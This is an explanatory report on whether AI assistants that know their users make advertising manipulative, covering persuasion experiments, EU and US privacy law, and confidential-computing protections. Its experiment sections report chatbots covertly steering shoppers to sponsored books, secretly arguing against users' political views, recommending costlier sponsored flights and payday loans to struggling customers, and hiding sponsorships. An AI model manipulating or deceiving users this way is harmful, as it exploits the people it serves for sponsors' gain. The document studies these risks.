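Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its ads in February 2026, criticizes them because people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. She calls these chats "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. Dash and colleagues' study of saved memories supports her, since about half of the entries recorded something psychological. Meta instructs Muse to note when its user responds best to nudges.

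An assistant can also build a rough profile quickly. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot inferred its users' demographics, interests and personality from no more than 30 minutes of use.

The claim that knowing the user makes an assistant's advertising manipulative is well supported for weak points that people disclose, but much less so for those a system has to infer. The main objection is that a provider can know what someone fears without knowing what will make them buy. Inferences about personality are also poor, as they were for the classifiers trained on ChatGPT histories. But Nora has said that she is afraid at night, so a provider doesn't need to infer her personality to sell her an alarm.

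### Tailored political messages

Some of the best-known evidence that tailoring works comes from experiments by Sandra Matz and colleagues. They found that consumer ads and political appeals matched to people's personalities or values could beat general ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes this as a result about how persuasive people found the messages, which may not predict what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust but did not consistently change their donations.

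Another often-cited result is an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents this as the gain from personalization over a persuader without personal data. The figure comes from a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. It compares GPT-4, equipped with its opponent's demographic details, with human debaters. It therefore combines the effect of the details with the effect of replacing a person with a machine. An increase in odds also sounds larger than the change in probability. Starting from an even chance, it gives

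$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 64\%.$$

In the largest test, personalization added little to a model's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 people who each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. Giving the model information about the person added less than one percentage point of opinion change. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%.

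Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports a similar result from a separate study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues. The AI messages in that study moved people's views by about 2.5 to 4 points, but customized messages did no better than a single general argument.

Later work suggests that a model may gain little from knowing people's age and job if it already persuades them with a large number of facts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

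These experiments show that a few demographic details add little to a good political argument, but they don't show whether much richer data, such as a detailed record of someone's fears, would add more. *Successive Training Stages* gives its models seven survey answers about each reader, whereas an assistant may have years of private conversations. The evidence is also surprisingly sparse, with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finding only one study that explicitly used personalization.

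### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An assistant could also influence its user gradually, over many ordinary conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with a full-featured chatbot built for the study and used by 3,160 registered voters from three US states. The chatbot behaved normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. A second group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject. A control group received neither kind of persuasion.

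The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

The chatbot rarely found an opening. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect, 0.034 standard deviations, by the increase in the share of people who received one:

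$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07.$$

This is about 0.09 points on the five-point scale, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

The result is strong evidence that a company could not easily change its users' politics in secret. It is weaker evidence about the effect of profiles, because the experiment neither varied how much the chatbot knew about people nor told it to use their fears.

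### Purchases

Assistants get many more chances to mention a product than to mention basic income. When Tang and colleagues ran 1,000 real chatbot prompts through their advertising system, it mentioned a product in 433 of the replies. People also ask assistants directly what to buy, and many probably care less about their brand of alarm than about how they vote.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalog. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Five leading models ran the chatbots. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The last column shows how many of the books they named were sponsored, counting people who noticed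 nothing as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

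Shoppers chose sponsored books much more often when the models were told to sell them, but including those books in a chat made little difference by itself. The models often promoted sponsored books by neglecting the others. Adding caveats about unsponsored books and describing them flatly were the tactics most closely linked to a sponsored choice, with estimated increases of 20.9 and 18.9 percentage points. Fitting the pitch to the shopper came third, at 11.8 points. These figures are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. The models could also use only what shoppers had revealed in that session.

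The experiment may overstate how much a chatbot could influence an expensive purchase. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, although the average price in the catalog was $7.40. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates across groups as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. But most people in every group may have cared little about their choice, which would make them easy to steer. People choosing a car or a loan might resist more.

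*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* reports two studies of charitable donations that tested tailoring more directly. Personalized appeals raised more than general ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worst in both, so an advertiser that relies on a false inference about a user may lose money as well as annoy the user.

Tailoring advertising to the user may help to sell things, but the evidence is mixed, and the effect of drawing on a long personal history is unknown. A conversational model told to sell can be very effective without such a history.

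### Who gains from using the profile

The provider has a financial motive to use the profile, as Ray's auction showed. If a company were paid for each sponsored sale, a chatbot that sold as well as the ones in the book experiment would be worth far more to it than a list of search results.

Hitzig worries about what this motive does to a company over time. She spent two years at OpenAI, helping to shape how it built and priced its models, and left on the day it began testing ads. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she does not think ads are wrong in themselves, since models are expensive to run. She doubts that OpenAI will keep its promises, and the title of her New York Times essay is an accusation that the company is repeating Facebook's mistakes. Her aim, quoted in Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*,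 is to "avoid excluding people from these tools and potentially manipulating them as consumers".

OpenAI also defends ads as a way to reduce exclusion, saying they let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). When OpenAI announced the ads, its cheapest paid plan, Go, cost $8 a month in the United States. Many Americans can afford that, but it would exclude some people, including some of those who most need free help with a lease or a job application. OpenAI also promises to keep ads separate from answers and away from sensitive conversations and, according to CMOtech, to always offer a version without ads.

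The need to fund free access is a good argument for having ads, but a weaker one for choosing them from people's histories. OpenAI already runs ads without personalization in the European Economic Area, so free access does not depend entirely on profiles. Profiles bring in extra income, but the company has not published how much free use that income pays for.

In *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbots with several price levels, tighter limits on ads improve answers but leave less money to fund their quality. Tighter limits benefit consumers overall when ads have badly degraded the cheaper plans, partly because a decent cheap plan forces the company to offer better value on expensive ones. This result is theoretical, and the balance could differ for a real company.

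The main objection to the claim about incentives is that manipulation can drive customers away. In the basic-income experiment, people whose chatbot had secretly argued with them were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale). They did not send noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to take part. In the book experiment, learning about the sponsorship led about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups to give up the book they had kept. These effects are fairly small, and a company faces them only if users notice the manipulation or someone tells them about it.

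OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had caused no loss of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Either harmless ads or ads that influence people without their noticing could produce these results, so they can't show whether the ads are manipulative.

### Noticing an ad inside an answer

Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, with targeted ads written into its answers, or with the same ads and a "Sponsored" link. The researchers did not mention advertising until participants had rated the chatbot. Across the ad groups, 67% to 88% of participants noticed brands or products, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. One participant who was writing a story thought the chatbot had mentioned Marvel because it suited the plot.

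In one study, people rated chatbot answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. A link about the ads made people trust the chatbot less, but about half of those who had the link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Some asked the chatbot to stop the ads instead, so controls inside the conversation might work better than a link. All the ads in the study were targeted, so it can't show whether the profile made the ads harder to recognize.

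In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted sponsored books, and 14.6% did when it also hid its purpose. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it had favored. Even fewer people noticed bias in the search engine, but its paid placement, unlike the chatbot's, barely changed what people chose.

Labels might help more than the measured difference suggests. The share of sponsored choices was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with about 400 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a reduction of around 12 points. Even then, people would have chosen sponsored books far more often with the labeled chatbot than with the search engine. Labeling is simpler in OpenAI's case because the ad is separate from the answer.

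### Sponsors' interests and users' interests

A company may not be able to rely on its model to refuse to act against the user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 23 models as travel agents whose instructions encouraged but did not require them to favor sponsoring airlines. The simulated customers could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

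The models also responded to hints about the customer's wealth, such as their occupation. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well-off and 49% of those who seemed poorer, so most models recommended it less often to the people who could least afford the extra cost. But in another test, where the customer had already asked for a different flight, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 Next brought up the sponsored one more often for poorer customers when reasoning step by step.

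When models brought up a sponsored flight that nobody had asked about, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never disclosed it, but it did not describe the sponsored flights more favorably.

The most troubling test resembles Ray's situation. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the loans at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time, which shows that a model can recognize the harm and decline.

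Wu and colleagues wrote the customers' messages themselves, and the models they tested are about a year old. Newer models may behave better, and no company has said it gives its assistant instructions like these. The tests show only that a company can't assume a model told to favor sponsors will still protect users.

Users can sometimes protect themselves by adding a short request to their message. When *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated parts of the experiment on ten open models and two from OpenAI, the most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in OpenAI's. Asking Nora's assistant to list all the alarms in a table may produce a fairer comparison. But users must first suspect that they need one, and the request might not work on a model trained, not just instructed, to favor sponsors.

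### Where the argument succeeds

The four claims do not hold equally well for choosing a finished ad, wording an ad for one person and shaping the assistant's own answer.

| Claim | Choosing an ad | Wording an ad | Shaping an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows weak points | Established for what users disclose | Established for what users disclose | Established for what users disclose |
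| Tailoring increases the effect | Plausible, but better matching is not the same as influence | Mixed evidence | Chatbots sell very well; the effect of a long history is untested |
| The provider gains | Yes | Only if the tailored wording sells more | Yes, unless users find out and leave |
| The user can't detect it | The ad is visible, but the reason for it may be hidden | The ad is visible, but other people's versions are hidden | Well supported by experiments |

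A provider that only chooses among finished, labeled ads has little chance to deceive its user about who is speaking, but it can still exploit a vulnerability by choosing which product to show and when. More clicks would not prove this, because a profile also helps the provider find people who already want the product, and an ad that reaches them may change nothing. To measure influence, the provider could select people from their profiles as usual, withhold the ad from a random half and compare what both halves buy. If people short of money took out many more loans when they saw the ad, the worry about Ray would be well founded.

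The argument is currently weakest for ads worded for one person. An ad that used Ray's guilt about his daughter would be objectionable whether or not it sold more loans, but there is no good evidence yet that it would sell more.

The case that knowing the user makes advertising manipulative is strongest for sponsored answers. Yet the chatbots in the book experiment changed people's choices using only a few minutes of conversation. A hidden sponsor is enough to make an answer manipulative, even if the assistant knows nothing else about its user. None of these experiments compared a chatbot that had a shopper's full history with one that had only the current request, with both selling the same product. That comparison would help show how much a profile adds.

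## Consent and the laws on profiling and advertising

Companies can defend ads chosen from a person's profile by saying that the person agreed to them and can turn the personalization off, but this defense depends on what the person agreed to. European Union law defines consent narrowly and bans a few kinds of advertising even with consent. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a use of a profile that is legal in one state can be illegal in another.

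### What consent requires

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement, which a person gives by a statement or a clear action. The company must explain who will use the data and why. People must be able to refuse without suffering for it, and to withdraw their consent as easily as they gave it. Silence does not count as consent, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Planet49* (2019), a case about cookies, that a pre-ticked box does not count either. A personalization switch that is on by default therefore does not produce consent under EU law, even if users can easily find it.

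Informed consent is difficult when people misunderstand the product. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students in their early twenties, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some believed it lasted only for one chat window. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data. A third group, often with technical experience, described software that picks out and summarizes what matters, which is close to the truth. Many admitted they didn't know, and one had turned memory on without ever opening the page that manages it.

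These mistakes can lead people to choose the wrong protection. Someone who thinks that opening a new window deletes the record may tell the assistant more than they otherwise would. People worried about their chats being used for training may turn off memory, although OpenAI has a separate setting for training.

Participants felt even less in control of what ChatGPT inferred. One compared it to "running naked", and others wanted to see and delete each inference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people who can't form an accurate picture of the system can't properly consent to it.

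The study is too small to show how common each misunderstanding is, and its educated young participants probably knew more than the average user. Several were wrong about a consequence of using the assistant, which was how long it would keep what they told it. Their consent differs from that of surgical patients, who don't know how to operate but do learn the likely consequences.

### Agreeing in advance

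A user can agree to a described kind of inference, such as what they might want to buy, but it is much harder to agree to a conclusion that neither the user nor the provider has reached yet. Wang and colleagues found that people are poor at judging what a model can infer from a text. Monteiro's participants minded surprising conclusions most, and a consent form can't describe those in advance.

The provider could ask for consent when it draws the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new memories could wait for the user's approval and that the system should treat important inferences as guesses for the user to confirm. This would also catch errors, but the frequent requests would be tiring. Dash and colleagues' data show about one new memory for every eleven messages. At that rate, someone who sends 30 messages a day would get nearly 1,000 requests a year and would soon approve them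 without reading. Sometimes the request itself would do harm. For example, a woman who has told nobody that she is pregnant may not want a request to save that fact to pop up on her phone.

A company may find new uses for personal information after people have shared it. Someone who told ChatGPT about a divorce in 2024 could not have agreed then to its use in advertising, because ChatGPT had no ads. The company can ask for fresh consent that covers old chats, but few people remember two years of conversations well enough to know what they would be agreeing to. People could more easily give informed consent for future chats only, but the advertising system would then lack the history that makes a profile valuable.

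A user can't consent on behalf of another adult. The GDPR doesn't apply to Denise when she discusses her sister Carol's debt for purely personal reasons, but it does apply to the company that stores what she wrote. The company needs its own legal ground for holding information about Carol. It must also normally tell Carol that it has the information, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Helping Denise word one message may qualify as a legitimate interest, but using Carol's debt to choose ads would be much harder to justify.

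Broad consent would be more reasonable if providers owed their users a duty to act in their interest. People often give open-ended permission, as when an executive lets a secretary read all her mail without foreseeing what will arrive. But the secretary has duties to the executive, and selling information from the mail would break them. EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an October 2026 analysis from a US privacy group, warns that the word "agent" may lead people to assume that the software has a similar duty.

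### What the GDPR adds to consent

Several duties under the GDPR apply even when a person has agreed. *Purpose limitation* means a company may collect data only for stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. *Data minimization* means it may use only the data necessary for each purpose. An assistant needs to know about Owen's milk allergy to plan dinners, but not to choose a car ad.

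Every use also needs one of six legal bases. The three that matter most for advertising are consent, necessity for a contract, and the company's legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the person's.

EU law is stricter about "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sex life and sexual orientation. A company may not process these unless an exception applies, and for advertising the realistic exception is explicit consent. Finances and marital status are not on the list, so Ray's debts and separation would get only the ordinary protection, even though a lender could use them against him.

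People can object, without giving a reason, to a company using their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. The company must then stop. They can also demand erasure if they object in this way, if they withdraw the consent that the company relied on, or if the company no longer needs the data. The company must act without undue delay and normally has a month to respond, so OpenAI's 30-day deletion period can fit within the rule. There are exceptions, including one for legal claims, but a background summary isn't exempt just because the user can't see it.

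### Three rulings on advertising and sensitive data

The first ruling, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian conflict-of-interest law. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that people who received public funds had to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and that the authorities published the declarations online. In August 2022 the Court of Justice held that data likely to reveal someone's sexual orientation indirectly gets the same protection as data that states it openly, as the law firm Wiggin explains.

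The reasoning doesn't depend on a public register, so it should cover an assistant that infers an illness from someone's chats. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* says that removing the sensitive categories from a database may not be enough for companies that keep profiles, because they must also check for proxies and inferences.

The limit of this protection is less clear. Taken literally, it could turn a question about soft cheese into health data, since the question slightly raises the probability that the user is pregnant. In *Lindenapotheke*, a 2024 case about online orders for pharmacy medicines, the Court accepted that such orders are health data even if the buyer is only probably the patient. But buying a medicine is much stronger evidence of a person's health than asking about cheese, and the Court has not set a minimum probability.

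The second ruling, C-252/21, dealt with Meta's legal basis for ads. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta combining Facebook data with data from other sources. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, ruled on July 4, 2023, according to FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023).

Meta had argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with users. According to Thomas Helbing's summary, *CJEU, Judgment of 4 July 2023, C-252/21, Meta Platforms/Bundeskartellamt*, the Court allowed this basis only for processing that is "objectively indispensable" to the service. Computer Weekly reported that the Court also rejected legitimate interests as a basis for Meta's personalized ads without consent. The campaign group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems has spent years suing Meta, read the judgment as requiring freely given consent for advertising.

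Applied to an assistant, the ruling means that remembering a user's diet may be indispensable to a service that promises to remember it, but using that information to choose ads is not. The provider would need separate consent for that use.

The Court also ruled that people can freely consent to data processing by a company as dominant as Meta, as long as they can refuse the extra processing and still use an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Companies and regulators have argued about that phrase ever since. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, for making users choose between paying and accepting ads based on their combined data.

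In the same judgment, the Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A provider therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the health information it inferred about a user was wrong.

The third ruling, C-446/21, limits how much data a company can use even for lawful advertising. Schrems had complained that Facebook showed him ads aimed at gay people. In October 2024 the Court held that data minimization forbids a company from using all the personal data it holds to target ads "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". The ruling, published in EUR-Lex's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), applies to any controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process data, and mentions a social network only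 as an example. It therefore also covers the provider of an assistant.

OpenAI would have great difficulty complying if it brought personalized ads to the EU and based them on every chat a user had not deleted. But the Court did not specify how many months of data a provider may use, so one that used the past 90 days and left out some subjects might comply. The Court also held that Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for ads. Similarly, a user's blog post about their depression would not allow an assistant's provider to look for signs of it in their private chats.

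### Whom the Digital Services Act binds

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, bans ads targeted through profiling that uses special-category data. It also bans profile-based ads to users when the service is reasonably certain they are minors. Neither ban has an exception for consent, so both go further than the GDPR.

The bans apply only to "online platforms", which are services that store information for users and spread it to the public. Facebook and Instagram clearly qualify, and the ban applies there even if the data came from a chat with Meta AI. A private conversation with an assistant isn't spread to the public. ChatGPT does let people publish chats through links, but a public feature doesn't make a service a platform if it is minor and purely ancillary to another service. The bans therefore probably don't cover the ads under ChatGPT's answers. If the Commission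 treated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, OpenAI would have to keep a public library of its ads, but the bans would still apply only to platforms.

The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap because it also applies beyond platforms. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a loan ad timed for the days when Ray has no money, but significant harm from a single $100 loan would be hard to prove.

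### The Digital Omnibus is not yet law

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the EU's cookie rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The most important proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that data would not count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. An advertising profile stored under a code number could then have lost much of its protection.

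The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position on October 21, 2026, and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the existing definition. Its position would allow AI developers to train models on sensitive data under new safeguards, and would require consent for fewer kinds of cookies.

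The European Parliament has to agree on its position before the final negotiations can start. noyb's *Ranking* analyzed over 1,000 amendments that its members proposed on data protection and cookies alone. On December 7, *Digital Omnibus*, from Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that wants the proposed changes to the law, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the EPP, was split. Until the institutions agree, the existing GDPR applies.

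### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC can easily pursue a company that promises not to use health chats for ads and then does so. If the company made no promises, a case is much harder to bring because the FTC would have to prove the injury.

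The FTC's 2023 case against BetterHelp, an online counseling service, is a close precedent. BetterHelp had promised customers privacy, then gave their email addresses to Facebook and other companies and disclosed that they had sought therapy. It did this to advertise to them and to similar people. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Meta has been under such an order since 2012, and later paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken it. A false promise about Muse could therefore cost Meta more than it would cost a company without that history.

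In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, mainly to find out how they test for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they use or share what people tell their chatbots. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the FTC could use the answers in later cases.

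### What the states add

California's privacy law explicitly treats inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, "psychological trends" or other characteristics. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see inferences that a business generated itself. People can also tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, including health information.

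Other parts of the law fit assistants less well. The right to delete covers information a business collected from the consumer, so it may not cover conclusions the business drew itself. The right to opt out of targeted ads covers data from other companies' sites and apps. A provider that uses its own users' chats to choose ads inside its assistant can therefore fall outside that rule, much as it could fall outside the advertising industry's definition of behavioral advertising.

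Washington's My Health My Data Act defines health data to include information that a company infers from other data, even by machine learning. Companies need consent to collect or use health data unless they need it to provide a service the person asked for, and people can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue. Colorado's privacy rules also require consent for most sensitive inferences, but some other states protect only a health "diagnosis", which may not cover an inference made by software.

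Utah passed a law specifically about chatbot advertising in 2025. It bars providers of mental health chatbots from using what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. This would rule out nearly all profile-based advertising, but only on chatbots that offer therapy or that a reasonable person would expect to offer it. Most general assistants would probably fall outside the law, although people discuss mental health problems with them too. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have procedures for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors that they are talking to software, but it doesn't restrict advertising.

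### Enforcement so far

The largest recent privacy penalty against Meta came from a New Mexico state court. In September 2026, a jury found that Facebook had broken the state's unfair practices law 43 million times. The case concerned its statements about privacy after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on up to 87 million users. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Picchi, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers*, CBS News). Meta plans to appeal.

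At up to $5,000 per violation, the total could have exceeded $200 billion. The judge's figure works out at about $580 per violation, with 15% annual interest until Meta pays. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mathew found Facebook had exploited users' inability to verify its statements. He also found that it had promised an investigation while knowing its records were too poor to enforce deletion. Meta's chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech".

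The legal theory in this case could apply to AI assistants, though the case is not about AI. Many of the companies' promises about assistants are also hard for users to check, and a state with a similar law could punish a false promise without a new AI statute.

Meta reached a separate settlement with nearly every other state in August 2026. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections* (Smalley, 2026) put it at $17 billion, while *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (Digital Journal, 2026) gave $18 billion. The settlement mainly concerned harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram, though the states also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13. Only $459 million of it related to Cambridge Analytica. Among other changes, Meta must offer young users a feed that an algorithm has not personalized.

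Regulators and courts have barely begun to act on assistants. EPIC's criticism of Muse is an analysis, not a legal complaint. The Spanish regulator's request for an EU-level review concerns trackers on chatbot sites. Rijo notes that the researchers ran the tracker tests in Spain, so EU cookie rules applied, but some of the trackers that stayed active after a refusal may have been technically necessary and therefore legal. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a provider may use an assistant's memory to choose ads.

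### One inference in four places

Martin is an invented user who has never told his assistant that he is depressed. For three weeks he has written to it at 3 a.m., asked for excuses to avoid his friends and mentioned that he isn't eating much. The assistant infers that he is probably depressed. The advertising system uses this inference to predict that he will click on an online casino's ad, and the casino outbids a therapy service. The table shows how the law would treat the provider's use of the inference for ads in its own service.

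| Where Martin lives | Does the law protect the inference? | May the provider use it for ads? | What can Martin do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, France | Yes, as health data, even if it is wrong | Only with explicit consent; never on a social network | See it, object, demand erasure, complain or sue |
| Seattle, Washington | Yes; the law names inferred health data | Only with consent | See it, withdraw consent, demand deletion or sue |
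| Los Angeles, California | Yes, as part of a profile | Yes, until he limits its use | See it and limit its use |
| A state with no privacy law of its own | Not specifically | Yes, unless this is deceptive or unfair | Complain to the FTC or the state's attorney general |

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, wouldn't help Martin in any of the American examples, because it covers doctors, insurers and companies that work for them, not a general-purpose assistant.

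These answers apply if the provider has recorded the inference. But its software, like the system in Ray's auction, may have learned only which users tend to click, without recording "depressed" anywhere. The provider could then argue that it holds a prediction about clicks, not information about Martin's health. That argument is weak in the EU, where the provider's aim doesn't matter, although a regulator would still have to show that the prediction reveals his condition. The argument is stronger in Washington, where the law covers information that a company uses to link a person with a health condition.

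Martin's right to see his data would not help him much in that case, because the reply might list only the times of his messages and a string of numbers. A regulator would learn more by comparing paired test accounts.

Strict rules would also block some ads that Martin might have welcomed. If a provider in Lyon can't use the inference to sell him a casino account, it also can't use it to show him the therapy service unless he explicitly agrees. The provider could still offer help within the conversation, where Martin can respond and no advertiser has paid for his attention.

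## What technical protections can and cannot prevent

If an assistant infers that Martin is depressed, the law can punish its provider for misusing that conclusion, but only after someone finds out. Technical protections can make some misuse impossible. Some hide data from the provider's staff and servers. Others limit what the provider or the assistant can do with data it can read. The difference matters because a provider could hide Martin's chats from every employee and still show him the casino ad, if the software that picks the ad runs in the same sealed system as the chats.

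### Processing on the device

The simplest way to keep a conversation from a provider is to run the model on the user's own phone or laptop. The provider then has no copy for its reviewers to read or for a court to demand. The main drawback is that the model needs capable hardware. The Irish Times (2026) described Muse Glimmer, a Meta agent that runs locally and can analyze a document without sending it online, but the columnist's own laptop couldn't have run it.

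Local processing moves some of the risk to the device. An attacker who takes over a local agent can use it to reach the files on that machine, and police can seize a phone. Data stored locally may still be processed elsewhere. OpenAI's Computer History keeps its text memories on the user's Mac but sends them to OpenAI when they are needed to answer a question.

### A request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

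*Confidential computing* means processing data in hardware designed to prevent the server's operator from reading it. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's working memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so other software on the server can access that memory only in encrypted form.

The user's device also needs to check what software is running inside. So the chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The signed fingerprint is called an *attestation*.

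Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. In 2026 it began running some of them on Google's servers, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced. A request to the system goes through these steps:

1. The device handles simple tasks itself. It sends harder ones to Apple's servers or, for the largest model behind the rebuilt Siri, to Google Cloud, according to The Next Web.
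2. Before sending anything, the device checks the servers' attestations. It accepts only servers whose software fingerprints appear in a public log.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. A relay run by another company passes it on and hides the user's internet address.
4. The server decrypts the request in protected memory, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the device.
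5. The server deletes the request and the answer.

Gotechtor reports that Apple publishes the software for outsiders to inspect and pays researchers who find flaws. A researcher can compute the fingerprint of the published software and compare it with the log. If Apple ran a version that secretly copied requests, users' devices would not send it anything unless Apple had added that version's fingerprint to the log. The log can't show whether the published software contains mistakes, so someone has to look for them.

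Private Cloud Compute depends on hardware from more companies when it runs on Google's servers. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud says it and Apple have open-sourced the software that runs the host machines so that others can inspect it. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple planned to publish an updated security guide later that year.

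### What auditors found in WhatsApp's version

Meta built a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp, where Meta's servers otherwise can't read messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 problems, including eight that might have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of the problems.

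In one case, the server loaded some of its settings after the chip had taken the fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used a setting to load code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have received a valid attestation. In another, the attestation contained nothing to show that it was new. An attacker who broke into a server once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta now restricts the settings and ties each attestation to a random value from the user's connection.

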